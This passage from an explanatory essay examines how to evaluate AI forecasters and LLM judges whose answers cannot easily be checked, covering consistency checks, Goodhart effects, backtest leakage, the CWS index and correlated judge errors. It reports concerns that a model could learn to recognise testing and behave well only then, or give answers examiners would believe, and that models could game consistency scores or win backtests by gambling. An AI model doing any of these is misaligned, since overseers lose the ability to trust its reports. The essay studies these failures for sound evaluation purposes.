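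These results depended on choosing which side to correct. If a model promises to refuse hateful requests but complies with them, it can become consistent either by refusing or by withdrawing the promise, so the developers have to know that the promise is the part to keep. With the coins, the flips served as a fixed standard because the question was about the model's own behaviour. A forecaster's probabilities for an event and its negation offer no such standard.

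Pres and colleagues acknowledge that forcing consistency could make a model too rigid where context should change the answer. They also raise the more serious concern that strong pressure for consistency across every situation might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. They reply that a consistent model is easier to oversee and that one trained to describe itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive. That is plausible if the training works as intended. But a model that has learned to give the answers its examiners would believe could also describe itself consistently, so Pres and colleagues are assuming much of what they need to prove.

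### When the measure becomes the target

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their consistency scores could "Goodhart" them. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. They measured the correlations between consistency and accuracy in forecasters that nobody had trained on the checks. If a developer trains a good forecaster and a poor one until both have almost no negation violations, the negation check can no longer separate them.

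A low score can be misleading even without such training. In Dragonevskiy's first tests, an untrained model with 7 billion parameters had a median arbitrage profit of only 0.0001, but it was close to certain about almost everything. Extreme answers are easy to keep consistent, so part of its good score came from overconfidence.

One response is to keep some checks out of training. Dragonevskiy trained a different model, Phi-3.5, on one way of phrasing negations and then tested it on another. The bettor's median profit against the model was 0.0052 on the new phrasing, nearly 700 times higher than on the trained one but still far below the 0.126 for a model trained without the bettor. Most of the improvement carried over to the new phrasing, but a developer who reported results only on the trained phrasing would have greatly exaggerated it.

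Improvement can also spread to a different kind of check. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average profit on transitivity, which the bettor had never targeted, fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while learning facts alone raised it to 0.020. This result is better than ArbitrageForecaster's, perhaps because training changes the model itself. But the transitivity questions used the same relations as the training questions, such as one mountain being higher than another, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

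A reserved check keeps its value only if developers don't use it to make decisions. Dragonevskiy saved several versions of each model and kept the one with the best combined score for accuracy, negation and agreement between formats. The score used questions that were new to the model, but the choice still favoured versions that did well on the negation and format checks. Transitivity didn't affect the choice, so it is the cleaner test.

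Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write new checks that it expects the model to fail, so that the model can't prepare for a fixed list. Dragonevskiy tried a limited version, in which a small neural network learned to divide its stake among eight possible bets. Four used real logical relations, and the other four were decoys that could never guarantee a profit, such as pairing a statement with the negation of an unrelated one. Without labels for which bets were real, the network learned to put 75% of its stake on the real ones, and the model trained against it became about as consistent as one trained against the perfect bettor.

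The decoys earned nothing because the program that generated the questions also had a list of every possible combination of answers. Nobody has such a list for questions in ordinary language. With those questions, an adversary rewarded for violations could succeed by writing faulty ones, and a model trained on them would learn to give equal probabilities to events that are not equally likely. So people would still have to check a sample of the adversary's questions before training a model on them.

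## Adding evidence from outside the system

A system can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. To find out whether it is, the examiner needs evidence from outside the system, such as outcomes, people's checks of the answers they can verify, or the answers of other systems.

### From a pass to a verdict

In this invented example, an examiner thinks a new forecasting system is either reliable, coherent but biased, or incoherent. The examiner might base the starting probabilities for each possibility on experience with similar systems.

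| Kind of system | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 40% | 95% | 54% | 7% |
| Coherent but biased | 30% | 90% | 38% | 10% |
| Incoherent | 30% | 20% | 8% | 83% |

After a pass, the examiner multiplies each starting probability by the chance of passing, which gives 0.38, 0.27 and 0.06. The examiner then divides each product by their total, 0.71, to get the updated probabilities.

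A pass makes it unlikely that the system is incoherent but barely helps distinguish a reliable system from a biased one. The odds that the system is reliable rather than biased rise only from 1.33 to 1 to 1.41 to 1. Ten passes on independent tests would raise them to about 2.3 to 1, but repeated tests of one system are rarely independent. The result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the examiner had started with 20% for reliable and 50% for biased, the same pass would have raised these to 27% and 64%.

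### Marking some of the answers

Suppose the system gave each of 40 unrelated events a 50% chance, and 8 of them happened. If its forecasts were right, the expected number would be 20, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. The result is 12 below that, or 3.8 standard deviations, a discrepancy that a negation check would have missed. With correct forecasts, 8 or fewer events would happen in about one in 11,000 such tests.

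To update the verdict, the examiner also has to say what a biased system's results might look like. If a biased system is equally likely to produce any number from 0 to 40, it has a 1 in 41 chance of producing exactly 8, about 350 times the chance for a reliable system. The odds were 1.4 to 1 in favour of reliability and are now about 250 to 1 against it. If 20 events had happened, the odds would have risen to about 7 to 1 in favour.

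These figures assume the events are independent. If all 40 questions were about one country's economy, a recession could determine the answers to many of them. With an average correlation of 0.2 between outcomes, the variance would be 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8 times as large, and 8 events would be only 1.3 standard deviations below the expected number. The examiner should therefore spread the marked questions across subjects and periods.

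### From checkable questions to the rest

Marked answers are evidence about unmarked ones only if the system makes similar errors on both. Suppose the examiner thinks a system has a 70% chance of being reliable on uncheckable questions if it is reliable on checkable ones, and a lower chance if it is not. Then no number of marked answers can raise the examiner's confidence that the system is reliable on uncheckable questions above 70%.

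A general habit such as overconfidence probably carries over from one kind of question to another, but knowledge of a particular subject may not. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, see little evidence that success on current benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general. One reason is that the questions are unrepresentative. About half of the 6,402 questions they counted in ForecastBench, a leading benchmark, came from one database of armed conflicts.

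A system that is worse at predicting rare disasters can also get a better Brier score, which matters to someone worried about those disasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers their score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score of about 0.10.

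An examiner can partly test how well accuracy carries over to longer forecasts by checking whether the systems that do best on one-month questions also do best on one-year questions. If they do, it is reasonable to expect something similar at two years, but much less reasonable at twenty.

A system like the human simulator in the vault example poses a harder problem, because it gives the answers its examiners would believe. The most useful marked questions are therefore those a well-informed person would get wrong without the answer key, such as the outcome of an unpublished experiment with a surprising result. A system that gets these right is not just imitating human beliefs, at least on that subject.

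### Testing on past events

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often backtest by asking a system about past events as if they had not yet happened. The answers can leak in several ways. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because only her death could have settled the question by then. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another needed no real forecasting for reasons like this. Examiners can address the problem by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the test date.

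Search tools can leak answers too. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date gained that association only in 2021. A model may also find or remember what human forecasters said about a question, so matching their accuracy doesn't show that it can forecast well independently.

A coherent forecaster can also win a backtest by gambling. Suppose the test is set in 2023 and most of its questions depend on the 2024 US presidential election, a toss-up at the time. If a forecaster treats one result as certain and makes every other forecast fit it, it has an even chance of easily beating an honest forecaster. An examiner who compares many systems over one period may well pick a lucky gambler. Repeating the test over separate periods, each with its own starting date, makes this much less likely.

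Auditors often compare a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data to check whether it has memorised outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that a similar comparison can raise false alarms. They gave five leading models only questions that resolved after their training data ended, and split the questions by date. Relative to human forecasts, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions. An auditor would normally take this as a sign of memorisation, but the likely reason is that models know more about the period just after their training than about later periods.

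Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't separate memorisation from this legitimate advantage, so the examiner needs an outside reference. One is the exact date when the training data end, because the legitimate advantage should fade gradually after that date, while the advantage from memorisation stops abruptly. Another is a comparable model whose training ended before any of the events.

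Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the score. If a system would forecast 60% without it and the event doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 30%, cuts the error by three-quarters, to 0.09.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Psychologists who study human experts have a measure for cases where nobody can mark the answers. Weiss and Shanteau introduced the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). It combines discrimination and consistency, the two silver standards that Mellers and colleagues describe, in a single ratio:

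CWS = variation between cases / variation between repeated judgments of the same case.

In this invented example, three doctors each estimate the chance of heart disease twice for three patients.

| Doctor | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Between cases | Between repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20% | 45%, 55% | 80%, 90% | 2,450 | 50 | 49 |
| B | 45%, 55% | 45%, 55% | 45%, 55% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
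| C | 90%, 80% | 55%, 45% | 20%, 10% | 2,450 | 50 | 49 |

Doctor A's average estimates for the three patients are 15%, 50% and 85%, so the variation between cases is 2 × (35² + 0² + 35²)/2 = 2,450. Each of the six estimates is 5 points from its patient's average, so the variation between repeats is 6 × 5²/3 = 50.

The index shows that doctor B can't tell the patients apart. But it gives A and C the same score even though their rankings are opposite, so at least one of them is consistently applying a bad rule. A doctor who judged patients by height could score just as well.

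Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the CWS index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental addition and multiplication under time pressure, and 12 golfers putted from nine places. The rank correlation between CWS and accuracy was 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers. Closeness to the group's average correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.70 and 0.89. Both groups were small, and Weiss and colleagues recommend using the group average only for tasks that people do reasonably well.

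The index may not even separate experts from novices. *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, by Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, reports two studies. In the first, qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk of flying in various kinds of weather, and the three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly.

Language models have the same weakness, since a model may be responding reliably to the wrong feature. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) found that seven models' answers depended reliably on the item they saw, but warned that this is not evidence of competence without an independent reference.

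### When systems agree or disagree

If two systems give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

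Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for their accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose one that, in its simplest form, is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of answers (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, they exceed that rate by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The examiner needs some questions with known answers to estimate the models' accuracy. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

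They also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41%.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such judges were each wrong 8% of the time and their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be wrong less than 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong about 5% of the time, so the second judge adds little evidence.

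Hossain and colleagues summarise the loss of information with the formula

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation].

The three strong judges count as about 1.4 independent judges, while a group of ten weaker judges with a correlation of 0.21 counts as about 3.5. But a higher effective number of judges doesn't guarantee better verdicts. A mixed group of 11 judges had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

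A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of questions, but an examiner without the answers wouldn't know which answer to trust.

Disagreement between judges can sometimes prove that at least one of them isn't good enough, as well as that someone made a mistake. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm that sounds when no possible answer key would make every judge good enough. In the paper's example, two judges compare 25 pairs of replies and decide whether reply A is better, reply B is better, or they are tied. One judge answers A 5 times, B 10 times and tie 10 times. The other answers A 4 times, B 18 times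 and tie 3 times.

Suppose the examiner requires both judges to be right on more than two-thirds of the true A's, and likewise for the B's and the ties. One judge answered A only 4 times, so there can be at most 5 true A's. By the same reasoning, there can be at most 14 true B's and 4 true ties. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so at least one judge must fail the requirement.

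In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel claims that the alarm would sound for any requirement above 46%. This appears to be wrong. If the true answers were 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties, both judges could be right on at least two-thirds of each kind, and this would be consistent with the published counts of how often their answers matched.

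The alarm can't identify which judge is bad, and it assumes that every comparison has a right answer. It also can't go off when all the judges give the same answers, however wrong those answers are.

### What a report should state

A report on a test of this kind should give readers enough detail to repeat it and to see what the verdict covers. It should state:

1. The relations tested, which of them are hard constraints, and how many question tuples people audited and found faulty.
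2. The exact version of the system, whether it saw related questions together, how often the examiner repeated them, and how large a mismatch counted as a violation.
3. The failure rate on a random sample and the size of the violations, with any cases from a directed search listed separately.
4. Whether the developer trained the system on similar checks.
5. The number of marked questions, their subjects, and the dates of the forecasts and outcomes. Paleka and colleagues recommend at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, with results broken down by topic and by how far ahead the forecasts looked.
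6. For a backtest, the end date of the training data, any search tools the system used, and the assumption behind any correction for leaked answers.
7. For comparisons between systems, the accuracy of each and the correlation between their errors on marked questions. Goel and colleagues also want developers to publish results for each question so that others can calculate this.
8. The examiner's probabilities before and after the test, and the kinds of question to which the verdict does not apply.

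In the invented example, the report would conclude that the system is coherent but almost certainly biased. Events it gives a 50% chance probably happen between 10% and 35% of the time. If all 40 questions resolved within six months, the report should add that the system's forecasts more than six months ahead remain untested.
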